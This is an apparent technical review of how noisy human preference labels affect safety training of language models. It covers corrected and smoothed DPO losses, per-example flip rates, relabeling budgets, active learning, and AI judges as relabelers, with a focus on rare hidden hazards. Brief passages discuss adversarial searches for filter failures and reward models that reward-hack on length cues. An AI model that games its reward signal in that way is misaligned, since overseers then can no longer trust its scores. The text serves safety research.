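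Redwood recommended searching for the most blatant failures and updating the model more often during the search. Blatant failures should also be easier to label, so this might reduce label noise. The filter had only 304 million parameters, and Redwood thought the models were too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. The exact failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but a failure rate of a few in 100,000 still requires labels with an error rate at least that low.

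### Learning when a mistake can't be undone

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, the goal is to maximize the product

$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\cdots\times\mu_T$$

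Unlike an average, this product shrinks toward zero as small risks accumulate.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and learns only from the mentor's answers. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent must either keep asking constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But when the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless, the agent can ask less and less often, while its added risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero.

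Both results assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can therefore rely on earlier advice in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. This assumption is hardest to satisfy when a dangerous request closely resembles an ordinary one, because the agent must represent the two differently enough to recognize that it should ask for help.

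In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to environments where actions have permanent effects and the agent must also earn reward. In their simplest example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help. They prove that for an agent with a mentor and local generalization, both the average shortfall in reward and the rate of questions can approach zero.

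Progress could be extremely slow, because the bound on total regret grows as *T* raised to the power (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4 million times as many steps, and describing text usually takes far more than ten dimensions.

Applied to preference data, the approach in both papers suggests asking experts about unfamiliar, dangerous requests before the model answers them, instead of waiting for failures to appear in new training data. But both papers measure the agent against its mentor, so if the experts share a misconception about a hazard, an agent can meet the guarantee by copying their mistake.

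## Whether robust losses protect rare cases

Because experts can't answer every dangerous question in advance and developers already have large datasets with many wrong labels, many researchers change the training objective so that wrong labels do less damage. Some of these robust losses use an estimate of how often labels are flipped to cancel the effect of the errors on average. Others give less weight to labels that look wrong. Both approaches can fail on rare cases, because the estimate may not apply to them and their correct labels may look wrong.

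### Correcting for a known flip rate

The corrected version of DPO proposed by Chowdhury and colleagues computes the usual loss on each pair twice, once with the label as recorded and once with it reversed, and combines the results:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

With a flip rate *e* of 20%, this is 1.33 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the reversed label.

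To see why the subtraction works, write *L_right* for the loss on the label before any flip and *L_wrong* for the loss on its opposite. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − *e*, so the expected corrected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)L_{\text{right}}-eL_{\text{wrong}}}{1-2e} + e\,\frac{(1-e)L_{\text{wrong}}-eL_{\text{right}}}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}\,L_{\text{right}} = L_{\text{right}}$$

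The *L_wrong* terms cancel, and (1 − *e*)² − *e*² equals 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is the true flip rate, the loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss on clean labels.

Correcting the loss increases its variance. A flip changes the corrected loss 1/(1 − 2*e*) times as much as the ordinary loss, so the variance due to flips is 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as large. Noise raises the number of labels needed by the same factor.

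A common alternative is label smoothing, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} + e\,L_{\text{reversed}}$$

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful, but it doesn't undo the flips. If 20% of the labels on a clear-cut pair are flipped, smoothing at 20% raises the wrong response's share of the training weight from 20% to 32% and shrinks the better response's lead from 1.4 points to 0.75.

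Chowdhury and colleagues show that correction adds *e*/(1 − 2*e*) to the strength of each label's push on the scores, while smoothing subtracts *e*. The table shows the effect when the model already scores the better response 4 points higher and *e* is 20%. Positive numbers mean a push toward the better response.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a reversed label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
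| Ordinary | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.18 |
| Corrected | +0.35 | −1.32 | +0.02 |
| Smoothed | −0.18 | −0.78 | −0.30 |

The corrected loss gives the same average push as clean labels, but a reversed label does more damage than under the ordinary loss. In a common case, many correct labels make up for this. If the only label on a rare case is wrong, no correct labels offset it, and its push never falls below 0.33 however long training lasts. Under the ordinary loss, the push fades as the model comes to agree with the label. Under smoothing, it stops once the gap reaches 1.4 points, which limits both the damage from a lone wrong label and the benefit of a lone correct one.

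Correction works well when its assumptions hold. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. Corrected DPO earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, while ordinary DPO earned 0.88 and smoothed DPO 0.83. But every label was equally likely to be flipped, the scores were averages, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

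They also trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips, setting *e* to 10%. Corrected DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback without adding noise and tested each on seven sets of prompts. Smoothing lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons.

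### One flip rate for every kind of pair

The proof that correction is unbiased requires the true flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that developers know this rate, and suggest choosing it in practice by testing different values on held-out data. Common cases make up most of that data, so they largely determine which rate is chosen.

Suppose the loss assumes a flip rate of *e*, but labelers flip a fraction *f* of the labels on some kind of pair. A correct label, which occurs with probability 1 − *f*, gives the wrong answer a weight of −*e*/(1 − 2*e*). A reversed label gives it (1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). The average weight on the wrong answer is

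$$\frac{-(1-f)\,e + f\,(1-e)}{1-2e} = \frac{f-e}{1-2e}$$

If a robust loss assumes that 10% of labels are flipped, but 40% are flipped among pairs from rare cases, its correction lowers the weight on the wrong preference in those pairs only from 0.4 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. On a clear-cut pair, the better response's lead rises only from 0.41 to 0.51 in log-odds. A small group of pairs with a 40% flip rate could easily go unnoticed in a dataset with an overall rate of 10%.

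| True flip rate | Weight on the wrong answer, ordinary loss | Smoothed at 10% | Corrected for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.375 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The last row is the most worrying because correction strengthens the labelers' mistake when they usually get a hazard wrong. Smoothing weakens the mistake slightly, but the wrong answer still scores higher than the right one.

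A higher estimate of the flip rate would help the tail pairs but hurt the common ones. Assuming a 40% flip rate removes the wrong answer's weight on the tail pairs, but changes it to −1.5 on the common pairs, whose true flip rate is 10%. The loss then rewards ever larger score gaps on common pairs, and flips cause 25 times as much variance as under the ordinary loss.

### Losses that discount surprising labels

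A flip rate can also adjust the model's prediction instead of the loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use

$$L = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives the recorded label and ε is the estimated chance of a flip for that pair. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance of seeing this label after a possible flip. With plentiful labels, a wrong estimate causes the same error as before: assuming 10% flips when the true rate is 40% leaves the model 37.5% confident in the wrong answer.

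This loss differs in how individual labels affect training. Suppose ε is 10% and the model gives the recorded label only a 2% chance. The label's push on the model is 0.98 under the ordinary loss but 0.14 under this loss, because the label is probably a mistake. Under this loss, the push is strongest, at 0.5, for labels that the model considers 25% likely.

Other methods also discount suspicious pairs but identify them differently. *PORT* (2026) describes Winsorized DPO, which limits the influence of outlier pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* describes a method that gives less weight to fragile pairs, those whose preference a small training step could easily change. Wrong labels were more common among fragile pairs in its tests, but the paper cautions against treating the ranking of pairs by fragility as an estimate of data quality.

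Discounting labels that look wrong can make a dataset more accurate overall while removing every correct label on its rare cases. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 preference pairs that all look like ordinary chemistry questions, 100 involve a hidden hazard and call for a refusal. If labelers flip 5% of labels in both groups, the labels that favor a refusal include 95 correct ones on hazardous questions and 4,995 mistakes on harmless ones. A learner that treats all of these labels as errors is right 98% of the time. If it discards them, 99.995% of the remaining labels are correct, but the only labels left on the hazardous questions are the five wrong ones.

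This happens because the model can't distinguish the hazardous requests from the harmless ones. If it could, perhaps because every hazardous request mentioned the same toxin, it could learn from the 95 correct labels, which outnumber the five wrong ones. Discounting is therefore most dangerous when hazardous requests resemble ordinary ones.

Cho and colleagues go further and reverse labels that strongly conflict with the model's scores. Their method compares each pair's current score gap with a running average to divide the pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, it's reversed, or the two responses are too close to rank. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the corrections, which are strongest where one possibility clearly dominates. In the chemistry example, the method could reverse correct labels that favor refusal and train the model to comply.

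Cho and colleagues checked whether the model was merely confirming its own predictions, and report that the sorting remained stable. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, their method beat ordinary DPO in an average of 60.5% of comparisons, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But reversing 95 labels in 100,000 would barely affect a general benchmark.

Pan and colleagues discard suspicious labels instead of reversing them. They use optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of data so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here it pairs recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, and a pair matches closely if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. The method keeps only the closest matches. It works best when the share it keeps is about one minus the noise rate, so with 20% noise it would discard about a fifth of the data.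 A correct label on an unusual hazard is a likely candidate for removal if the model's predictions for similar texts all disagree with it.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of single responses, flipping labels with a procedure from earlier work on instance-dependent noise. Compared with ordinary training, *R*² (the share of the variation in the true labels that the model's predictions explain) rose from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Language models trained with the improved reward model also scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher on three safety benchmarks. The researchers report safety results separately from those for other skills, but don't break them down by how rare the hazard is. They acknowledge that the method relies on clean labels being more consistent across similar texts than noisy ones. This could fail, they warn, when noise resembles the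 regular patterns of clean data, as a bias shared by labelers would.

### Estimating a flip rate for each example

Xu and colleagues' loss allows the chance that a label is flipped to differ from pair to pair. They estimate this chance from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and how strongly the model prefers one response to the other. Training alternates between updating this estimate and updating the language model. When the estimate exceeds 50%, the loss trains the model toward the opposite of the recorded label, so in principle the method can correct a systematic error.

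To test it, they simulated labeling errors that depended on the features of each pair, flipping the label wherever the error probability exceeded 80%. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the flipped data. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, their method picked the better response in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 53.9% for smoothed DPO. Corrected DPO scored 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

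It makes sense that corrected DPO failed, because every pair above the threshold was labeled wrong and the rest had none of the added errors. If the loss assumes that 40% of labels are flipped everywhere, it gives the wrong answer a weight of (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3 on the flipped pairs, so the model learns those errors three times as strongly as it would without the correction.

However, the test suited Xu and colleagues' method. They let it use only response length to detect the simulated errors, yet its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true error probabilities, so the errors must have followed length closely. Length wouldn't reveal that a labeler had missed a fatal drug dose, because the dangerous answer may be as long and as fluent as a safe one. The estimated flip rate for that pair would be close to the average for similar-looking pairs, as with a single global estimate. Xu and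 colleagues report overall accuracy and win rates, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

Since noisy labels alone generally can't reveal such uneven flip rates, Pan and colleagues add a small set of verified labels in *CleanRM*. Their method applies to single responses marked good or bad, and gives each one two flip rates, one for a good response marked bad and one for a bad response marked good. It works in three steps:

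- A small network guesses both flip rates for each response from the model's internal representation of the text.
- The method uses those rates to estimate the true labels, compares the estimates with verified labels on similar texts, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch.
- The reward model trains on a corrected loss that uses each response's own flip rates.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that depended on the predictions of a model trained on the original labels. The table gives *R*² on clean test data. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

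| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one global flip rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Correcting with a single flip rate achieved about half of CleanRM's improvement on HelpSteer but only a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset. This is good evidence that correction works better when it follows the pattern of errors. Two language models trained with the corrected reward models also scored 0.11 to 0.23 higher on three safety benchmarks than when trained with uncorrected ones.

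Those benchmark scores are averages over many harmful requests, and a random sample of verified labels mostly covers common cases. Suppose a hazard accounts for 10 of 100,000 examples. If developers verify a random 5%, there is a 60% chance that they check none of the ten. The network must then estimate the hazard's flip rates from other texts, and its estimates could be too low if the hazard resembles something labelers judge well. Pan and colleagues found that average accuracy on UltraFeedback stopped improving once they used about 60% of their verified labels, but more labels could still improve accuracy on rare cases.

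### A reward model with fewer surface cues

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* changes the reward model itself to stop it from relying on cues such as length. A response's score is the sum of many factors, each multiplied by a weight that is the same for all responses. Neither the factors nor the weights can be negative, and training pushes most of them toward zero. The model also represents them as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers. On comparisons whose worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

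To test the effect of noise, the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels. Unlike most studies of robust losses, theirs reports safety separately. The table gives RewardBench safety scores, in percent, for two 2-billion-parameter models trained on 40,000 pairs:

| Reward model | Gemma, original labels | Gemma, 25% flipped | Gemma 2, original labels | Gemma 2, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
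| Ordinary | 59.9 | 54.9 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Label smoothing | 53.8 | 66.9 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 80.9 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 85.1 |

The Bayesian version raised the first model's safety score by 23 points with flipped labels and by 21 points without added flips, so most of the gain with flipped labels came from a better reward model overall. The second model gives clearer evidence of robustness, since flips lowered the ordinary version's score by 8.5 points and hardly changed the Bayesian version's. Some differences may be due to chance. For example, the first model's score with label smoothing was 13 points higher after the flips, which is unlikely to be a real benefit of noise.

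Results on Chat Hard were less consistent. With flipped labels, the Bayesian version raised the second model's score from 48.7% to 59.2%, but the first model's score fell from 43.9% to 43.2%. The flips were uniform, so the experiment didn't test errors concentrated in particular cases.

Fewer surface cues should help with rare requests if the remaining factors reflect what makes a response harmful, which they don't always do. In an analysis by GPT-5, one factor was active both for needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, and for instructions for violence or crime. Since the weights can't be negative, this factor raises the score in both cases. A factor that matters only for a very rare hazard may also disappear in training, because it barely improves the fit to the data and the method pushes weights toward zero.

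### Why the missing information must come from elsewhere

Suppose a dataset has ten labels on one unusual hazard, and seven favor a full answer over a refusal. Labelers may be wrong 30% of the time or, if they usually miss the danger, 70% of the time. The labels fit both error rates equally well, but a corrected loss that assumes a 30% error rate teaches the model to answer, while one that assumes 70% teaches it to refuse.

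A robust loss can reduce the damage from label noise when errors are random, the flip rate is roughly known and each kind of case has many labels. It can also correct a systematic error if it follows a feature the method can detect, such as response length. But it can't determine from a few noisy labels how often people misjudge a particular hazard, or whether a surprising label is a mistake or a rare correct judgment.

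A developer could multiply the loss on dangerous pairs by 100 to reflect the higher stakes, but this would also multiply the influence of wrong labels on those pairs, and the developer would first have to know which pairs are dangerous. Im and Li suggest checking how well a model's embeddings separate the preferences in a dataset before deciding whether to use a robust loss. This check can show where training is sensitive to noise, but not which labels are wrong. Verified labels, as in *CleanRM*, can identify the wrong labels for a rare hazard only if some of the verified labels cover that hazard or something that labelers misjudge in the same way.

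## Whether relabeling can repair rare cases

A developer can afford only a limited number of verified labels for rare hazards, and can collect them in two ways. Active learning, which means choosing which unlabeled pairs to send to labelers, can add examples of a hazard that the dataset barely covers. Relabeling, which means collecting new labels for pairs that already have one, can correct the examples already there.

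The case for relabeling is stronger when labelers make more mistakes. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method that chooses in each round whether to label new examples or relabel old ones. In simulations on robot-navigation data, relabeling seemed vital once labelers got more than 20% of examples wrong.

### What 2,000 extra labels can buy

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs with one label each, 500 of the pairs are high-stakes, and labelers err independently 20% of the time. About 100 of the high-stakes labels are then wrong. Adding four labels to each of the 500 pairs requires 2,000 more labels. A majority of five labels is wrong 5.8% of the time, so the expected number of wrong high-stakes labels falls from 100 to about 29.

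If the developer instead uses the 2,000 labels on random pairs, again four per pair, only two or three of those pairs will be high-stakes. The total number of wrong labels still falls by about 71, but nearly all the corrections are in ordinary pairs, where the model might have averaged out the mistakes anyway because it has many similar examples.

Relabeling costs less if it stops once enough labels agree. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) presents an algorithm that ranks examples and relabels each one only until a majority forms. Relabeling the 500 high-stakes pairs this way would take about 660 extra labels and leave 52 wrong answers. Stopping once three labels agree would give the same result as always collecting five, with about 1,320 extra labels instead of 2,000.

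This assumes the developer knows which 500 pairs are high-stakes. Suppose a search tool finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500 pairs. Relabeling the resulting 1,395 pairs takes 5,580 labels at four per pair. About 43 high-stakes answers would still be wrong, 20 of them among the 100 pairs the tool missed. Existing severity ratings could help with the search, such as the 0-to-3 ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF that Pan and colleagues used to create their safety labels. But a rater who misses a hidden hazard will rate the response as harmless.

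### When more votes make things worse

Relabeling increases errors if most labelers share a misconception. If 60% of them err in the same way, the majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three labels and 68% with five. Four more labels on each of the 500 pairs would raise the expected number of wrong answers from 300 to about 341.

Better judges or clearer instructions would help more. A specialist who errs 10% of the time and labels each pair once would leave 50 wrong answers. Hiring the specialist costs no more than the 2,000 ordinary labels if the specialist charges up to four times as much per label.

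A real dataset may contain both independent errors and shared misconceptions, so an overall improvement can hide worse labels on some pairs. Suppose labelers err independently 20% of the time on 400 of the high-stakes pairs, and 60% of them share a misconception about the other 100. Taking the majority of five labels per pair reduces the total number of wrong answers from 140 to about 91, but raises the number among those 100 pairs from 60 to about 68.

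Close votes provide some warning. The five labels would split 3–2 on 58% of the hard pairs and 26% of the others. If the specialist decided the 160 or so pairs with 3–2 splits, about 52 wrong answers would remain. Most of these would be on hard pairs where four or five labelers had agreed on the wrong answer.

### Why selection rules can miss a confident mistake

The simplest rule for active learning is to label the pairs the model is most uncertain about, where it gives each response close to a 50% chance of being preferred. If a model wrongly predicts a 98% chance that labelers would prefer a dangerous answer to a refusal, this rule puts the pair near the bottom of the list for labeling, even though the model's error is large.

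A second approach estimates how much information a label would add. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a measure called Fisher information:

$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}$$

Here *p_i* is the model's probability that the first response wins, and *d_i* is the difference between the two responses' internal features. The factor *p_i*(1 − *p_i*) is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.02 at 98% confidence, so a confident mistake gets about 13 times less weight than an even pair. It can still rank high if its features are unusual, because the rule favors sets of pairs that cover many directions in feature space. That doesn't help when the model represents a hazard much like an ordinary chemistry question.

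A third approach multiplies the chance of an error by its cost:

| Pair | Chance the model is wrong, by its own estimate | Cost of an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call about style | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hidden hazard, 98% confidence | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Hidden hazard, 99.99% confidence | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Choosing which pairs to relabel by expected harm catches the first hazard but misses the second, because it uses the model's own confidence to estimate how likely a label is to be wrong. A developer could instead have specialists check a random sample of high-stakes pairs and use the error rate they find. If that rate were 10%, both hazards would have an expected harm of 100.

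### Recent tests of active preference learning

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rules based on Fisher information performed best and were the most stable. They worked better when the researchers retrained the reward model after smaller batches of labels. But an existing reward model supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so its mistakes would have counted as correct.

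Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a goal that should suit rare cases: to pick the right winner for every pair in a pool. Their method estimates a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap. Once the whole interval is above or below zero, the winner seems settled and the method stops asking about that pair. A simplified version picks the pair with the largest value of

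$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

A pair with an estimated gap of 2 ± 1 scores −1, while one with a gap of 0.1 ± 0.3 scores 0.2, so the second pair gets the next label even though its interval is narrower. In a constructed example with *d* unrelated pairs, where one has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1, this method needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε² labels, compared with *d*/ε² for a method that always labels the pair with the least precise estimate. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

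The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so labelers are always more likely to choose the better response. If most labelers prefer a dangerous answer, the interval ends up on the wrong side of zero and the method stops collecting labels.

In tests on Anthropic's data, Zhao and Jun's simplified method predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. Those labels came from the same source as the training labels, so predictions that repeated the labelers' shared mistakes would count as correct. In an artificial test, 40 of 100 pairs were close calls that all depended on the same feature direction. Choosing the most uncertain pairs concentrated labels on these and left many easy pairs unsettled, even after 20,000 labels. A large group of similar close calls could use up a labeling budget in the same way.

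Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues reached a different conclusion about close pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two of them, and an AI judge chose the better one. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in percentage points:

| How the rule picks two responses | Average of four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
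|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as significant. By these thresholds, choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random for DPO and about the same for reward models. Using 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by rules that favored large gaps produced better DPO results than using 60,000 random pairs.

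Choosing large gaps might also expose some confident mistakes. If the reward model wrongly ranks a harmful answer first and a refusal last, this rule would tend to give the judge that pair to compare. But the method chooses only among responses to existing prompts, so it can't search for rare dangerous requests. Melikidze and colleagues suggest adding prompt selection in future work.

None of the main experiments in these three papers deliberately adds wrong labels or reports results for rare cases separately. The experiments show that a good selection rule can reduce the number of labels needed on average, but not that it finds labeling mistakes about unusual hazards.

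### Telling a wrong label from a rare one

Developers can choose which old labels to check by looking for conflicts between the label and the model's prediction. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) tested this on language tasks by reserving part of the labeling budget for rechecking the examples with the highest training loss. This selection method worked best of the four tested. Under the same budget, the cleaning methods matched or beat all the alternatives, including collecting three labels each for a third as many examples.

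Relabeling suspicious examples is safer than discarding them. In the earlier example of 100,000 chemistry questions, 5,090 labels favored a refusal, but only 95 of those were correct. A careful expert who checked all 5,090 would keep those 95 and correct the other 4,995. The expert would still miss the five hazardous questions where labelers preferred a full answer, because those labels match the model's prediction.

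Relabeling would cost less if a program could separate rare correct labels from wrong ones. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed a test for this. They split the data in half, train a model on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training on the second half alone and record when the model forgets each label from the first. The model forgets wrong labels quickly, because the second half has many similar examples with the right label, but it forgets rare examples slowly, because little in the second half contradicts them.

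On CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% wrong labels, the test ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 94% of the time. Ranking examples by how late the model first learned them did so 74% of the time. The test also worked with a pretrained language model on film reviews. One of the first labels the model forgot was "negative" for the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly".

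However, the paper's theory and artificial data place wrong labels only in common groups. If an example is both rare and wrongly labeled, nothing in the second half contradicts it, so the model should remember it about as long as a correct rare label. Conversely, if a rare hazard resembles ordinary requests, the ordinary examples would make the model forget a correct refusal quickly, as if the label were wrong. The test can therefore separate wrong labels in common groups from distinctive rare examples, but it probably can't separate right from wrong labels within a rare case.

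*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish wrong labels from difficult correct ones. In its example, one image of a harmless mole is mislabeled "melanoma" and another is labeled correctly but hard to classify. It also found that a model's predictions for mislabeled images usually disagree with the label throughout training, while its predictions for hard, correctly labeled images agree some of the time. Reward models are typically trained only briefly, which leaves little time for this pattern to appear.

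### Experts and AI judges as relabelers

Work on medical images has come closest to testing expert relabeling of rare cases. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) covers datasets with very noisy labels and few examples of some conditions. Its method first picks out the labels that look clean, then sends batches of the others to an expert and retrains the model after each batch. The expert therefore never reviews a wrong label that looked clean in the first step.

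Expert judgments can also improve the work of other labelers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each label affects a reward model's performance. In its experiments, these estimates detected labelers' biases and helped guide non-experts toward expert judgments.

AI judges are cheap enough to relabel everything, but they often disagree with people. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge relabeled 155,577 pairs and matched the human label on 68% of them. If their errors were independent, people and the judge would agree about that often if both were right 80% of the time, or if people were right 90% of the time and the judge about 72%. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whose labels are better.

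Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Some of them used AI models to flag labels that looked wrong, then either removed or reversed them. The table shows how another reward model scored the responses of Llama 3 8B after DPO training on the cleaned data:

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 6.93 |
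| GPT-4o disagrees: reverse | 5.77 | 5.75 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: reverse | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 3.27 |
| All six reward models disagree: reverse | 6.84 | 3.20 |

Removing flagged pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li explain that reversing a label helps only if the label was the problem, but many flagged pairs had two harmful responses, a vague prompt or a correct label. If 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, reversing all of them makes the 40 correct labels wrong, while removing them leaves no wrong labels from that group.

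The size of the effects on PKU-SafeRLHF is doubtful, though. Removing the pairs that most of the six models flagged raised the score by a third, yet removing only the subset that all six flagged roughly halved it. GPT-4o also judged the lowest-scoring model, at 3.18, equal to or better than the model trained on uncleaned data in 55% of comparisons. Removal can also discard the only labels on a rare hazard, and Shi and colleagues found that heavy removal reduced the safety benefit.

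Adding AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 test items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

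Relabeling may not repair rare cases even if every comparison is correct. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between expensive true answers and cheap judgments of which of two AI guesses is closer to the truth. Its theory assumes the cheap judgments are always right, yet if true answers make up a negligible share of the data, the final estimate doesn't converge on the correct value however much data there is. The paper is about statistical estimates, not reward models, but a label for the safer response is also only a relative judgment.

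### Replacing bad responses

Some preference pairs need a new response more than a new label, because both responses are unsafe and neither order provides a good example to imitate. In PKU-SafeRLHF, these pairs are far more common than pairs that reversing the label would fix. Kumar and colleagues give an example of the fixable kind, in which a user asks how to hide a license plate to steal gas, and the chosen response helps while the rejected one doesn't.

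Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt developed a way to replace bad responses in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025). They start with a model trained to imitate example responses, some of them wrong. Each round of refinement has four steps:

- Divide the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
- Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it didn't train on.
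- Ask an annotator to choose between the old and new response for each prompt.
- Replace up to 15% of the examples with new responses that the annotator preferred, then train a fresh model on the updated set.

Ye and colleagues compared refinement with using the annotators' choices for DPO. They tested both on mathematics, database queries and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests, with smaller models standing in for unreliable annotators. Refinement improved the models in every setting, while DPO brought little or no improvement. DPO needed a strong penalty to avoid learning the annotators' mistakes, but that penalty also kept the model from unlearning the errors in its original examples.

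They also had people working under time limits write 1,000 example responses and make 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. Refinement again did better than DPO. But this study left out unsafe requests, and they reported only an overall win rate for the earlier safety test, so neither shows what happens to rare hazards.

Ye and colleagues say that the examples improve as long as annotators choose the better response more than half the time. That is enough only if the model's new responses are right at least as often as the old ones. Suppose that, among prompts where exactly one of the two responses is right, the old response is right on a share *h* and annotators pick the right one with probability *a*. Accepting every choice then changes accuracy on these prompts from *h* to *a*.

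Suppose experts wrote the original refusals for an unusual hazard, and the old response is right in 90% of these disagreements. If annotators recognize the hazard only 60% of the time, refinement would eventually lower accuracy on those prompts from 90% to 60%. The 15% limit only slows this decline, so specialists would have to make the comparisons for such prompts.
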